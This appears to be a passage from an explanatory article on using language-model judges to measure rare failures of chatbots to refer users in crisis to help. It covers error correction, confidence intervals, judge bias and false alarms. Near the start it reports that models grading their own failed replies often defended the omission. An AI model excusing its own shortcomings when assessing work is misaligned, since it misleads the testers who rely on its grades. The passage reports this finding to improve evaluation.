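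Written criteria seem to help models grade replies. Rein and colleagues showed 22 models their own failed replies, each beside a reference reply that met the criterion they had missed. The models preferred the reference reply only 10.4% of the time when they weren't shown the criterion, but they could usually tell which reply met it once they saw it. When the failed reply left out resources, 39.4% of the models' explanations explicitly defended the omission. A model asked only whether a reply is good may therefore approve omissions it would make itself.

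### Why a good judge can be too crude for rare misses

At a miss rate of 0.1%, a judge that approved every response would be right 99.9% of the time and catch no misses. Overall agreement is therefore a poor measure of the judge. A tester needs the judge's sensitivity, Se, which is the share of real misses it flags, and its specificity, Sp, which is the share of correct responses it passes.

If p is the true miss rate, the judge flags a fraction Se of the misses and, by mistake, a fraction 1 − Sp of the correct responses. The measured rate is

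r = Se × p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p).

A judge that catches 90% of misses and wrongly flags 1% of correct responses sounds good. On a hard test where 9% of responses fail, it would report 9.0%. But if the true miss rate is 0.1%, it would report

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999 ≈ 1.1%,

which is 11 times too high. About 11 of every 12 flagged responses would be correct ones.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains how epidemiologists correct for the same problem in disease testing. Multiplying out the equation for r and collecting the terms in p gives

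r = p(Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp),

and solving for p gives

p = (r + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

With the exact values, this recovers the true rate of 0.1%. In practice the tester has to estimate specificity, and an error of half a percentage point overwhelms the answer:

| Specificity the tester uses | Corrected miss rate |
|---|---|
| 98.5% | −0.46% |
| 99.0% (the true value) | 0.10% |
| 99.5% | 0.66% |

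A negative miss rate is impossible, so the tester would report zero in the first case and more than six times the true rate in the last. Errors in sensitivity have a much smaller effect. Assuming a sensitivity of 80% instead of 90% would raise the corrected rate only from 0.10% to 0.11%.

To know specificity to within half a point, with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to label about 1,500 correct responses. Narrowing that to a twentieth of a point would take about 150,000. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. For n judged responses, and human labels on m₁ correct responses and m₂ misses, the variance of the corrected miss rate is approximately

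[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₁ + p² Se(1 − Se)/m₂] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

When the miss rate p is 0.1%, p² is one in a million, so labelling more misses hardly improves the estimate. The best split of labels in this example is about 330 correct responses for every miss. With 1,500 labelled correct responses and an unlimited number of responses scored by the judge, the 95% margin of error is still about 0.6 percentage points. Having reviewers read 1,500 random responses and count the misses themselves would give a standard error less than a third as large, so for failures this rare, adding the judge and correcting its errors makes the estimate worse.

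At Pinterest, a language model labels a daily sample to estimate how often users see forbidden content. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that if 0.1% of views are violations, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections false. They therefore tune the labeling mainly to avoid false positives.

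Comparisons between chatbots also need care. *DistressBench*'s second panel of judges, which shared no model with the first, gave scores 4.5 points lower on average but ranked the 25 chatbots almost identically. This suggests that the ranking is more reliable than any single score. A judge may also be more accurate on one chatbot than another. In the VERA-MH study, GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians was 0.92 on conversations with GPT-4o itself and 0.71 on those with Gemini 3 Pro, although each figure comes from only 30 conversations.

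Such differences can make a chatbot seem to improve when it hasn't. Suppose two versions of a chatbot both miss 1% of triggers, and the judge catches 90% of the misses from each. If it wrongly flags 1% of the old version's correct replies but only 0.5% of the new version's, the measured miss rate falls from 1.9% to 1.4%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises testers not to apply one model's correction to another without justification.

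A judge that flags nothing can be just as misleading. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, concludes that a reported failure rate of zero can't establish an upper bound on the true rate without independent human labels. If a judge flags no misses in 3,000 triggers, the upper bound on the miss rate is 0.11% if the judge catches 90% of misses, but 0.5% if it catches only 20%. A tester who doesn't know what share of misses the judge catches can't calculate a bound.

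### Reviewing the flagged responses

A better approach is to use the judge to choose which responses clinicians read. With 10,000 triggers and a miss rate of 0.1%, the judge in the example would flag about 109 responses, of which 9 are real misses. Clinicians can read all 109 and discard the 100 false flags, so the judge's specificity affects only how much they read, not the result.

The clinicians also need to read a random sample of the 9,891 responses that the judge passed, as with messages that a filter didn't flag. One of the 9,891 is a miss. If the clinicians read 1,000 and find no misses, there could still be about 30 among the rest, which would make the total 39 instead of 10. If they read 3,000 and find none, there could still be about 10.

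Because people check every flag, the tester can set the judge to flag responses much more readily. A judge that caught 99% of misses and wrongly flagged 5% of correct responses would be useless for measuring a 0.1% miss rate directly. As a first filter, it would give the clinicians about 510 responses to read, with only a one-in-ten chance that it had passed any of the 10 misses. Pinterest tunes its judge the opposite way because it normally reports the judge's figure without correcting it. When the figure moves unexpectedly, Pinterest also has experts review the flagged items that affect it most.

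Using three reviewers and a majority vote will reduce careless errors, but it can't resolve the clinicians' disagreements over whether a kind reply without a phone number is a miss. A tester could record each element of a reply separately, as DistressBench does, and publish the miss rate under several definitions of a miss.

### False alarms

All 718 conversations in DistressBench involve a user in distress, so the benchmark can't measure how often a model refers people who don't need a referral. VERA-MH can, but it treats flagging a user at no risk as a fault with low potential for harm.

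As with the filters that search for triggers, most alerts will be wrong unless the system is extremely specific. If π is the prevalence of triggers, the share of alerts that are right, which *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* calls the positive predictive value, is

Se × π / [Se × π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π)].

At a prevalence of 0.05%, a classifier that catches 90% of triggers gives 450 correct alerts per million messages, along with these false ones:

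| Specificity | False alerts per million messages | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9,995 | 4.3% |
| 99.9% | about 1,000 | 31% |
| 99.99% | about 100 | 82% |

For half of the alerts to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 2,200.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the alert does. At 99% specificity there are 22 needless alerts for every correct one. That seems acceptable if the alert is a small banner, since the user can ignore it. A false alarm does more harm if the chatbot interrupts a conversation about grief to ask whether the user is suicidal, and someone who is asked this several times may stop talking about how they feel. Wrongly telling a parent that their child is suicidal could damage the child's trust in both the chatbot and the parent. A company could therefore show a banner on weak evidence but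 require much stronger evidence before contacting anyone, and it should report a false alarm rate for each action.

### Data that would settle the dispute

Some of the disagreement is about what experts and users want from a reply, which researchers can measure. They could show several hundred replies to clinicians from different organisations, crisis-line counsellors, and people who have been suicidal. Each person would say whether each reply was acceptable and separately record which elements it contained. If the groups mostly agreed on which replies were acceptable, the researchers could work out which elements made them acceptable and base the definition of a correct response on those. If people who have been suicidal preferred replies that clinicians rejected, better grading would not resolve the conflict, and developers would have to decide whose standard to follow.

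Agreement still wouldn't show whether a reply helps. Voss reports that Kelly Zuromski of the nonprofit Crisis Text Line has said it is uncertain who follows through on a referral and whether the handoff works. A chatbot company could investigate this with a randomised trial that refers every user in crisis to a crisis line, some in a brief reply and others in a longer, more engaged one. With an ethics board's approval and users' consent, it could record who opens the link and ask them a day later whether they contacted anyone and how the reply made them feel.

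Such a trial could be fairly small. If 5% of users opened the link after a brief referral and 7% after an engaged one, about 2,200 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial measuring the effect on deaths would need about 15 million people in each group if one user in 10,000 died in the following month and the better reply prevented a tenth of those deaths. Crisis lines could supply some of the missing evidence by asking callers whether a chatbot had referred them and whether the referral had felt like help or like being turned away.
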